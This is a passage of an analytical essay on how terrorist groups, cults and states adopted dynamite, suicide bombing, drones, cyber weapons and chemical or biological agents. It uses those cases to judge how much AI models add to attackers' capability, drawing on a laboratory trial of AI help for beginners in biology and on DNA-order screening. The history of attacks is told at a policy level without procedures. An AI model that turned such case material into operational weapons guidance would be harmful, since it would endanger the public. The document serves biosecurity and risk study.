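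In the simplest version of the model, each extra year of a group's age lowered its odds of adopting suicide bombing by about 6%, so ten years roughly halved them. But age mattered mainly for religious groups. Their chance of adopting was 50–60% in the first five years, 27% at 15 years and 15% at 22. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5%, and age made no significant difference. Close links to al-Qaeda multiplied the odds about sixfold. Horowitz infers that religious networks put groups in touch with people who could teach the method, and that young groups had fewer habits to unlearn.

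The Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing. The IRA judged operations partly by whether its own members got away safely, and its headquarters kept direct control of the most important ones. Fatah, for years the leading Palestinian organisation, adopted the tactic almost two decades after Hezbollah, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), which compares the IRA, ETA and Fatah to successful companies stuck in old routines.

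### Could they not adopt, or did they not want to?

The IRA may have had good reasons to reject suicide bombing. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca argue that it depended on local people who would have turned against it if such attacks had killed many civilians. Horowitz replies that the IRA could have attacked only military targets, as the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka mostly did.

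Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), reanalysed the data and found that suicide terrorism doesn't support the theory. They think groups adopted the tactic when they faced armies too well equipped to attack in other ways. They measured how well equipped an army was by its number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Horowitz objected that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations.

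Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), admit that their measure is imperfect, but they also find serious faults in Horowitz's. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later counts as 23 years old, so "age" reflects when a group began and measures little of how bureaucratic it became. 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 2001, when suicide bombing was already famous, so some may have formed with the tactic in mind. Once Gilli and Gilli controlled for the enemy's armour, the theory's main variable was no longer significant in seven of their nine models.

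Culture may matter too. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* argues that collectivist cultures make it easier to recruit attackers.

The statistics therefore don't show whether groups that didn't adopt were unable or unwilling to. The evidence that groups learned from one another is stronger. Nearly every group that adopted up to 2006 had some direct or indirect contact with an earlier adopter. Some may have looked for teachers only after deciding to adopt, but they would still have needed teaching. A chatbot might now do part of that teaching, though it can't provide volunteers or persuade a reluctant commander.

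### Cheap, open and simple

Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2020) focuses more on the technology. In a closed technological revolution, governments and scientific elites control access, as they did with nuclear weapons. In an open one, ordinary people can buy the technology and find new uses for it. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin argues that today's digital tools resemble dynamite more than tanks or aircraft carriers. According to Hammes's review, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (2020), violent groups look for weapons that are cheap, simple, effective and easy to carry and hide.

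The AK-47 rifle shows how much access can matter. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948 and kept it secret, even from the North Korean army that Moscow was helping to arm. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book, recounts that the rifle reached insurgents during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. The Soviet Union then exported it widely, and allies built their own factories. The rifle was as simple in 1948 as it was later, so the delay in its spread came from the Soviet government's control over supply.

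Cronin and Horowitz mostly agree about cheap tools that fit what a group already does, but they differ over cheap tools that require a new kind of organisation. Horowitz would expect established groups to be slow to adopt these, however easy they are to buy.

### Twelve years from patent to revolution

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Mining and railway companies took it up so quickly that Nobel's sales rose from 11 tons in 1867 to 3,120 tons in 1874. The first notorious crime involving dynamite came in December 1875, when a time bomb exploded on the dock at Bremerhaven and killed about 80 people. The man who built it had meant to sink a ship and collect the insurance.

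Revolutionaries were slower to adopt dynamite. Standing Well Back's *Attacking the Tsar's train with IEDs, 1879* describes how the Russian group Narodnaya Volya planted three bombs to attack the tsar's train in November 1879. The group set off an explosion in the Winter Palace in February 1880 and killed Alexander II in March 1881. According to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, several dozen of its several hundred members worked on assassinations, and it had its own dynamite workshops.

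Irish nationalists based in the United States began bombing Britain in January 1881. *The Terrorist Cell* (Osborne, 2013) counts five campaigns up to 1896 by cells of two to twelve men. The last two campaigns were only attempted.

The order in which Irish groups adopted dynamite fits Horowitz's theory. Clan na Gael, founded in 1867, hesitated, and an impatient Jeremiah O'Donovan Rossa started a separate campaign in 1880. The Clan sent its own bombers in 1883. That three-year delay was short compared with the one that affected every group. Dynamite had been on sale since 1867, but until the late 1870s most revolutionaries were thinking about mass uprisings, in which a small bomb had no obvious place. Whelehan's *The Dynamiters* quotes an Italian anarchist who in 1881 contrasted the "classic school" of insurrection with the new method of tiny groups armed with dynamite.

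Making a reliable bomb was also harder than buying explosives. After the first attacks, British officials searched ships so closely that Rossa's men could no longer easily smuggle in finished bombs. They had to build them in Britain, and a "dynamite school" in Brooklyn taught them how. History Ireland's *‘Scientific warfare or the quickest way to liberate Ireland’* reports that the school was supposed to support itself by selling what its students made, but it relied on donations, which had reached $3,401.67 by the end of 1882.

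Its training didn't cover what to do after an arrest. Five days after being arrested with fellow bombers, one former student accepted a government offer to testify against them. Another, arrested over explosions in Glasgow, gave evidence and went free, while ten men went to prison. Many bombs failed to go off, and most of the rest did little damage. Even sympathetic nationalists mostly opposed the campaign.

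Cronin's best evidence is that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This suggests the supply of explosives mattered, but the factories served industrial regions, which also had the big cities, strikes and newspapers that attracted bombers.

Hammes credits regulation with reducing dynamite attacks in Europe, while bombings continued in the less regulated United States. Osborne attributes the decline in Irish dynamite attacks to British spies inside Clan na Gael's leadership and to growing support for Home Rule, which offered a peaceful route to self-government.

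Businesses adopted dynamite much faster than violent groups did. It improved work miners already did every day, while revolutionaries first had to invent a way of fighting that needed it.

### The Islamic State's drones

Armed groups owned drones long before they could buy good ones in a shop. *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) shows one that Pakistani forces recovered from a suspected al-Qaeda hideout in 2005. The Chinese company DJI began selling its Phantom, a camera drone that beginners could fly, in January 2013. By August 2014, the Islamic State was using a Phantom to film a Syrian army base.

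The group took another two years to kill people with drones. On 2 October 2016 a drone killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq. The Independent called this the first known case of the group using a drone as a deadly weapon. The men were examining the aircraft when explosives hidden inside it went off, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy. On 24 January 2017 the group released a video of drones dropping bombs. MEMRI's *A Decade of Jihadi Organizations' Use of Drones* reports attacks almost every day from then on.

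General Raymond Thomas, who led US special forces, described a day in early 2017 when 70 Islamic State drones nearly halted the Iraqi advance. At one point 12 were overhead, and the troops could only shoot at them with rifles and machine guns, according to VICE's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones*.

The Islamic State ran its drone programme with standard forms, purchase requests and receipts, which appear in internal documents that the Combating Terrorism Center obtained from Iraq. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces supplies through companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain, and attributes the programme's scale to centralised, bureaucratic manufacturing. The group already made ordinary weapons this way. Popular Science's *Report from ISIS factory of war reveals a vast, standardized arsenal* describes workshops that devoted far more resources to mass production than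 to experiments with drones.

Bureaucracy therefore seems to have helped the Islamic State, although in Horowitz's study it held older groups back. The theory can explain this, because a drone carrying a camera or small bomb improves what an army already does, and established organisations tend to be good at adopting improvements. But anyone can make the theory fit by waiting to see whether established groups adopt an innovation before calling it an improvement or disruptive. The theory is useful for forecasting only if someone classifies the tool beforehand.

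The drones were frightening, but they didn't save the Islamic State. In a news report preserved by News Sniffer, Colonel John Dorrian, the American-led coalition's spokesman, called them a threat to troops but "certainly not a game-changer" in the battle for Mosul. The drone campaign peaked in spring 2017. Coalition forces jammed the drones' radio links and bombed workshops, and DJI programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria. Users could get around DJI's restriction by altering the software, but Nobel had no such control over dynamite once it left the factory. AI developers similarly have more control over a hosted model than over one that users have downloaded.

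American businesses were hardly ahead of the Islamic State in using drones. They needed individual permission to fly them commercially until general rules took effect on 29 August 2016. More than 5,000 companies had obtained permission by then, and French businesses had been flying under general rules since 2012. The Islamic State first killed with a drone five weeks after the American rules took effect. So aviation law held back lawful users in the United States while the Islamic State ignored it, but the group still needed four years to make drone bombing routine.

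Later groups could copy a method that already worked. Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 attacks with explosive drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. Hamas used small drones to disable Israeli observation posts on 7 October 2023, and Syrian rebels used them in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2025 a drone attack in Colombia brought down a police helicopter and killed at least 12 officers. The Islamic State's branch in the Sahel claimed to have used drones in an attack on the airport in Niger's capital in January 2026.

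### Why states struggle with advanced weapons

Gilli and Gilli doubt that organisation explains suicide bombing, but they think it slows the spread of advanced military drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argue that these drones require specialised laboratories and experience to build, and bases, communications links and trained analysts to use. They found that even Britain, France and Germany had struggled to produce or adopt them.

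The forecast now looks too pessimistic about the spread of simpler armed drones. Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries, many of which could never have designed one. But buyers still need good intelligence and a way to protect the aircraft from air defences. Russia began shooting down many of Ukraine's TB2s once it had organised its air defences.

Cyber weapons also take more work than they appear to. Stuxnet was a malicious program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010. Jon Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet shows how difficult such an attack is. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, a way into computers that were not on the internet, and real centrifuges to test the program on. The operation took years and destroyed about 1,000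 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. AI could now write much of the code, but someone would still have to find out what equipment the plant used and how it behaved.

*No Shortcuts* (Smeets, 2022) explains why many states' military cyber forces do little. More than 40 states had announced such a force, but few had carried out operations with a significant effect. Smeets writes that a force needs people, exploits for software flaws, tools, infrastructure and organisation. People matter most, and they must include lawyers, linguists and analysts as well as hackers. A government that buys a costly exploit may therefore have nobody who can choose a target for it, keep the attack hidden and understand what it finds.

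But states can sometimes buy ready-made tools. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment found that at least 74 governments bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from devices between 2011 and 2023. Spyware vendors do most of the technical work, much as the makers of Artex did for criminals. Many customers want to spy on journalists' phones, so vendors can sell them a standard product, but there is no comparable market for attacks on one particular centrifuge plant.

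The following table is a judgement based on these cases.

| Friction for a state | Similar to a large company's? | Can money remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of models, hardware and exploits | Yes | Yes, for most states |
| Lack of technical skill | Yes | Partly, through contractors and finished products |
| Procurement and security approval | Yes | No, it needs a change of rules |
| Rivalry between departments | Yes | No |
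| Testing and reliability | Yes, with deaths or war as possible costs | Partly |
| Knowledge of a particular target | Little | Partly, but it takes time |

Rivalry between a state's own agencies can stop a cyberattack that would work. An intelligence agency that is secretly reading an enemy's messages may object if the army wants to disable the same network, because the attack would reveal the agency's access. Unreliable code can also expose an operation. Stuxnet spread to computers outside Iran, which helped to expose it.

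Money alone did little to speed up procurement at the Pentagon. In August 2023 it promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. Ukraine, fighting for survival, built up a drone industry far faster. Even so, its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases took more than 18 months to prepare. The 117 drones were small and cheap, and most of the work went into smuggling them into Russia and launching them at the same time.

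### AI in armies and terrorist groups

The US military adopted AI for analysing images well before it had chatbots. Project Maven, which finds objects in drone footage, began in April 2017 and reached troops fighting the Islamic State that December. By May 2025 Maven software had more than 20,000 active users. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that, with the software's help, about 20 people in one Army corps could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the corps' own comparison, based on exercises, but it suggests that the corps really did reorganise its work. The corps had practised with the system and its developers for years. NATO bought a product that already existed and got its version within six months of stating what it needed.

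Chatbots met more resistance from security officials. In September 2023 the US Space Force temporarily banned staff from using web-based generative AI on government systems. The Air Force released an experimental chatbot in June 2024, but the Army blocked it from Army networks in April 2025 over data security concerns. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service intended for about three million military, civilian and contract staff, starting with a version of Google's Gemini.

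That was three years after ChatGPT's release, and giving everyone access doesn't mean that most people use it well. But armies can move faster once a leader changes the rules. Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to have new models available within 30 days of their public release.

Terrorists have used AI mostly for propaganda. By November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated extremist content, and in March 2024 Islamic State supporters began publishing news bulletins read by artificial presenters. These uses change little about how a group works, because a supporter can make a video at home without asking a commander or learning to handle weapons.

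There are only a few documented cases of attackers using a chatbot to plan violence. On 1 January 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives, leaving seven people with minor injuries. Police called it the first such case they knew of in the United States, and OpenAI said the answers contained information already available online. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had also asked an AI program about explosives, according to the FBI. He killed himself and injured four others.

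Both men acted largely outside any organisation, so Horowitz's frictions hardly applied to them. A chatbot added little to searches they could have made anyway, and neither case shows that AI made the attack possible.

### How long the lags were

The table counts from the date in the second column, and "routine" means repeated use by the people named, not by every violent group.

| Tool and user | Available from | Lag to first documented use | Lag to routine use |
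|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite, criminals | 1867 | 8 years | No clear date |
| Dynamite, revolutionaries | 1867 | 12 years | 14 years |
| AK-47, insurgents | 1948, but secret | 8 years | No clear date |
| Suicide bombing, Tamil Tigers | 1983 | 4 years | No clear date |
| Suicide bombing, Fatah | 1983 | Almost 20 years | Soon after first use |
| Suicide bombing, Provisional IRA and ETA | 1983 | Never | Never |
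| Consumer drones, Islamic State | 2013 | 19 months for filming, 45 for killing | 4 years |
| Chatbots, bomb attackers in the United States | November 2022 | 25 months | No sign of it by the end of 2025 |
| Chatbots, US military | November 2022 | Under a year | 3 years, counting access for all staff |

The suicide bombing rows start from the Beirut barracks attack, which is when Horowitz considers the innovation mature. Before that, no group had shown the others what a sustained campaign could do. Adoption then roughly followed the S-curve. By Horowitz's figures, about a dozen groups had adopted the tactic by the end of 1999, and nearly 30 more had by mid-2006.

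Most of these weapons are famous because violent people adopted them. Cronin acknowledges this in the reply to Law and colleagues, which says the book studies two "standout technologies", not a random sample. The book also discusses explosives such as guncotton and gelignite, which never caught on in the same way. Old designs could also survive alongside new ones. Crossland (2021), in *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"*, follows the Orsini bomb, a hand-thrown device from 1858, through the first three decades of dynamite.

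Leaving out groups that never adopted a weapon makes adoption look faster than it was. If four groups out of ten adopt a weapon after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years and the other six never do, the average lag among adopters is five years, but the typical group never adopts it. If one group can use the weapon to kill thousands, though, the group that adopts it after two years may matter more than the other nine.

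## Chemical and biological weapons: materials and hands-on knowledge

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill large numbers of people and had far more money and scientific training than most violent groups. It worked on biological weapons on and off for five years and apparently harmed nobody with them. Its chemical weapons killed about 20 people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues explain both results in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), drawing on interviews with senior members of the cult, some of them on death row.

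### Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. One leader put its wealth at $1.5 billion, and the group spent an estimated $30 million on chemical weapons. It recruited many young scientists and engineers.

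In 1990 Asahara and other members stood for parliament and lost badly. Asahara then decided to bring about the apocalypse that he had preached the cult would survive. Members made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. They sprayed large amounts of it from trucks near parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill. The liquid had no effect on mice either, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it showed no signs of poisoning.

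That autumn police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. In 1992 it started again, this time with anthrax. In 1993 it sprayed bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings, but it had apparently obtained only a harmless vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

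The chemical programme got further. About 100 members built and ran a plant to make the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were hearing a lawsuit against it. Seven people died soon afterwards and an eighth died in 2008. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people. About 6,000 others received treatment. Many of the cult's other chemical attacks failed.

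German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, 56 years before terrorists first killed anyone with it. Aum's two sarin attacks killed few people for the money spent. The insurance fraudster's dynamite at Bremerhaven in 1875 killed about 80 people, nearly four times as many as both attacks together. In terms of the adoption inequality, sarin gave Aum no clear gain (G) over ordinary explosives. But the cult was drawn to exotic weapons, and also looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines.

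### Why the chemical weapons worked better

CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." But he thought a trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. The cult could also buy the equipment for its chemical plant on the open market.

Seiichi Endo, the head of Aum's biological programme, had studied viruses rather than bacteria. Aum therefore had a trained virologist, as well as a large budget and plenty of helpers, and still failed. This counts against Amodei's fear that AI will lift a loner to the level of a trained virologist. But Endo was working outside his speciality, and a good AI model can answer questions about bacteria as well as viruses.

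The cult's organisation made its work harder. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, including driving the trucks, and leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Secrecy kept the cult from recruiting specialists openly, as a company or a government can. It also avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, apparently because investigators might have traced them.

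Bleek argues that the biological programme had several problems, any of which would probably have ruined it. The cult seems to have had the wrong bacteria, but it would also have struggled to grow and spread the right ones. If an attack has four hard steps and a group has an independent 20% chance of managing each, its chance of managing all four is 0.16%. If AI raises the chance for one step to 80%, the total rises to 0.64%, but if it raises the chance for every step to 40%, the total rises to 2.6%. Moderate help with every step, which a general-purpose chatbot is more likely to offer, can therefore be more dangerous than excellent help with one.

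Bleek also attributes the failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. By contrast, investigators attributed the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 to an American government researcher who had stolen anthrax from the laboratory where they worked, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. Someone in that position already has the skill and the material, so AI would add little.

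### Delay or prevention?

Aum returned to biological weapons after each failure, which is a reason to doubt that difficulty alone would ever have stopped it. Suppose a group succeeds at a constant rate of s a year while it is active, and that police stop it, or it gives up, at a rate of r a year. The chance that it ever succeeds is

s / (s + r)

With r at 0.1, a friction that cuts s from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers this chance from 67% to 33%. If nobody ever stops the group and it never gives up, r is zero and the group eventually succeeds at either value of s. The friction then only lengthens the average wait from five years to 20. Friction can therefore prevent success only if something else can end the project during the delay.

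The police had several chances to disrupt Aum's weapons programmes. CNAS reports that Danzig's team called the police pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", but that even occasional police action led the cult to shelve the programmes several times. The 1990 arrests were unrelated to weapons but still set the cult back by more than a year. Testing the samples from 1993 might have exposed the anthrax programme before anyone died in Matsumoto.

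The biological frictions also shifted the cult's efforts to other weapons, which the formula leaves out. When its biological weapons failed, the cult put more effort into chemical ones, which it could make work. That was worse than no attack, but sarin doesn't spread from person to person as some diseases do. Frictions on the most destructive weapons can save lives even if determined attackers switch to other weapons.

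### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, central to the study of weapons programmes. They define it as knowledge that documents alone can't effectively pass on, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example is the atomic bomb. They recount in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first thought the hard part would be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all weapon designers stopped work and trained no successors,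 part of the skill would disappear, and a later programme would have to reinvent it even if it had the old documents.

The problem is worse with living things, because microbes are sensitive to how people handle them and so behave unpredictably. For *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and found that state programmes rarely achieved their goals, however much they spent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a lack of expertise the greatest barrier to making weapons from microbes. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that experts and information aren't enough, because success also depends on intangible things such as how managers organise the work. Aum fits this argument well, since its leaders told Asahara what he wanted to hear.

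Some scholars think Danzig and colleagues distinguish too sharply between biology and chemistry. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites work that finds tacit knowledge in every kind of science, and even in using a bread machine that comes with a manual. Aum's record supports this criticism, since many of its chemical attacks failed and an accident closed its sarin plant for months. The two fields probably differ only in degree.

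A more serious objection is that people can now buy much of the know-how. Kits come with prepared ingredients and instructions, companies make or sequence DNA to order, and robots can carry out some routine steps. Customers don't need to know how to do the work they pay for, just as someone who rents a botnet doesn't need to know how to build one.

Criminals sell botnets, but most sellers of biological services are lawful companies that can ask who the customer is and refuse the order. An attacker who buys know-how therefore has less to learn but may be turned away. Buying also helps little with the final stages of an attack, because no legitimate company sells services for them.

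### A trial with 153 beginners

AI models learn mostly from written material, so they should help least with tacit knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

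All participants received four hours of training in how to use AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. Each participant worked separately, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that used a harmless virus to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials but no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and which supplies to use. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

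The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
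| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, though it may have helped with growing cells. People who used AI also grew them about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them.

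The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people completed the central tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, the main result is compatible with anything from a fall of about ten percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of about seven.

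Righetti, a senior author of the trial, assumed a larger rise than the trial found in the model of bioterrorism described earlier, where AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. The trial doesn't refute that scenario, which concerns different people and a more capable AI system, but it found no sign of such a rise with the AI models of mid-2025. Experts and forecasters had also expected those models to help much more, predicting on average that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Estimates like Righetti's rely partly on the same kind of expert judgement.

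### Free access and uneven use

The trial also provides some evidence on adoption, which Righetti's model leaves out. Participants got free access to the best models, training in how to use them, and pay for their time. The average user sent 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used AI at all, and 40% never uploaded a photograph, which is one of the few ways to get a chatbot's help with what a person sees and does at the bench. A determined attacker would presumably try harder than a student in a summer study, but access doesn't guarantee full use.

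People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On criminal forums, too, people who had tried the early crime chatbots were much less impressed than those asking for access.

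The internet group's results weaken the case that tacit knowledge is a barrier, at least for growing cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this skill to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of beginners managed it with only the internet, which had videos of people doing it. Videos may convey some tacit knowledge that is hard to put into words.

Participants did worse at assembling DNA, for reasons less related to manual skill. They needed the AI models to analyse sequences and recommend the right materials, and the models often made mistakes in both. Better models could avoid these mistakes even if participants' manual skills didn't improve. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current models than it would be if all the failures had been manual.

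The participants used models from Anthropic's Claude 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several from OpenAI, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks of the trial. By December 2026 all of these models were at least 15 months old, and open-weight models had overtaken them in general ability. Trials like this take months to run and analyse, so their results will usually apply to models that developers have already replaced.

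The trial may also overstate what a beginner could do alone. Real attackers would have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials without attracting attention and combine all the steps, none of which the participants had to do. The models in the trial also had no safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests). On the other hand, attackers could work for longer than eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

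### Larger gains on a computer

AI helped beginners much more when the whole task took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had results from experts who used only the internet, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three.

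The lower end of this range is just above 2.62, the upper end of the laboratory estimate. One estimate measures accurate answers and the other completed laboratory tasks, so they aren't quite comparable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

Time is probably part of the explanation. AI is very good at finding and explaining information quickly, but someone with eight weeks and a search engine can find much of the same information. Suppose that after a day 20% of people without AI understand a procedure, compared with 80% of those with it. After two months the figures might be 85% and 95%. People with AI would be four times as likely to understand the procedure after a day but only slightly more likely after two months, even though the AI is equally good in both cases. In the laboratory, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but asked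 for the right ones no more often, so time doesn't fully explain the result.

Laboratory work also tests skills that a written answer doesn't. A correct plan can fail because of a contaminated sample, and a beginner may not recognise the contamination or know what to ask about it. New programmers on criminal forums had similar trouble with code they couldn't repair. Zhang found that AI models alone often did better than beginners using them, so beginners were losing some of the benefit even on computer-based tasks.

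The computer study suggests that AI can already do much of the planning that once required training. AI greatly shortens the delay for someone who was held back by planning, but it does much less for someone who lacks a laboratory, materials and practice. Experts in neighbouring fields may gain the most, because they have the laboratory skills and lack only some of the knowledge. Neither study tested such experts.

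### How a biotech company compares

Biotech companies can also get a good plan from AI much faster than they can carry it out. If a project needs six months of design and 18 months of laboratory work, using AI to halve the design time shortens the whole project from 24 months to 21. Cells grow no faster for an attacker than for a company, and both have to make their product and find out whether it works.

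But the company has staff who can judge what the AI suggests. Hong and colleagues cite several demonstrations in which AI helped trained researchers work faster, and suggest that the beginners in their own study gained less because they lacked expertise. The company can also ask a supplier why an experiment failed, hire someone who has done it before, or pay another laboratory to repeat the work.

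This table is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Source of delay | Biotech company | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work and testing | Yes | Yes, usually with worse facilities |
| Materials and equipment | Orders openly | Has to hide the purpose |
| Skilled staff | Hires openly | Can approach only people it trusts |
| Advice when something fails | Suppliers, consultants and other scientists | Very little, because a question may expose the plan |
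| Safety and quality rules | Must follow them | Can ignore them, at the risk of poisoning or infecting itself |
| Clinical trials and approval | Often years for a medicine | None |

If the comparison ends with a medicine on the market, regulatory approval matters a great deal because it delays only the company. An attacker has no reason to prove that a weapon is safe. If the comparison ends when AI becomes routine in laboratory work, companies should reach that point well before attackers. They have better laboratories and more expertise, and they can use AI on many projects, while an attacker may have only one.

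Skipping tests can also slow an attacker down. Aum sprayed its supposed toxin even though mice had survived it, and wasted years on weapons that didn't work. A company can also deceive itself about a failing project, but its investors, partners or rival scientists may notice. Only the cult's own members were in a position to notice its failures, and they had reason to keep quiet.

### Screening DNA orders

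Most frictions in this field come from the difficulty of the work, but synthesis screening is a deliberate safeguard. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer sends. Before making it, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order it.

Ordinary scientists should hardly notice screening, because most orders contain nothing dangerous. Few other frictions burden attackers so much more than everyone else. In the formula above, screening lowers s when an order is refused and raises r when a suspicious order reaches the police.

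*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped pay for Active Site's trial. The funder wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to keep cheap and easy access.

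If 80% of companies screened orders and 90% of those recognised a particular dangerous order, that order would fail 72% of the time when placed with a random company. But screening by those companies would not stop an attacker who knew which others would let the order through. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies would do so.

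Screening covers only some routes to a weapon. It wouldn't have stopped Aum, which worked with natural bacteria and industrial chemicals, or the 2001 letters, which used anthrax from a laboratory. It matters most for the kind of attack Righetti modelled, in which someone builds a virus from its published sequence. AI's help with planning is also most worrying for this kind of attack, so screening can offset part of the uplift.

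American law on DNA screening still leaves much of the market uncovered. Companies began screening voluntarily. The non-profit security organisation NTI reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a new government policy applies to federally funded science, but covering everyone else would take an act of Congress. NTI says the text for such an act already exists.

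Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support for a screening law in both parties and among the companies, but warns that gridlock in Congress could delay it. Hopkins also recommends that the US standards agency, which runs the programme *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, develop technical benchmarks so that regulators can check whether screening works. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. If the United States made screening a condition of selling to American customers, foreign companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it even without an international treaty.

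## Who wants to attack, and whether one early user is enough

Screening DNA orders stops an attack only if somebody wants to carry one out and has chosen a method that needs made-to-order DNA. Threat models that go straight from a capability to its use take these choices for granted. Written out in full, they assume that five things are true of the same person or group:

1. An AI model can help to cause the harm.
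2. They want to cause it.
3. They know that the model can help.
4. They can get the model, use it and do the rest of the work.
5. They prefer it to the other means they have.

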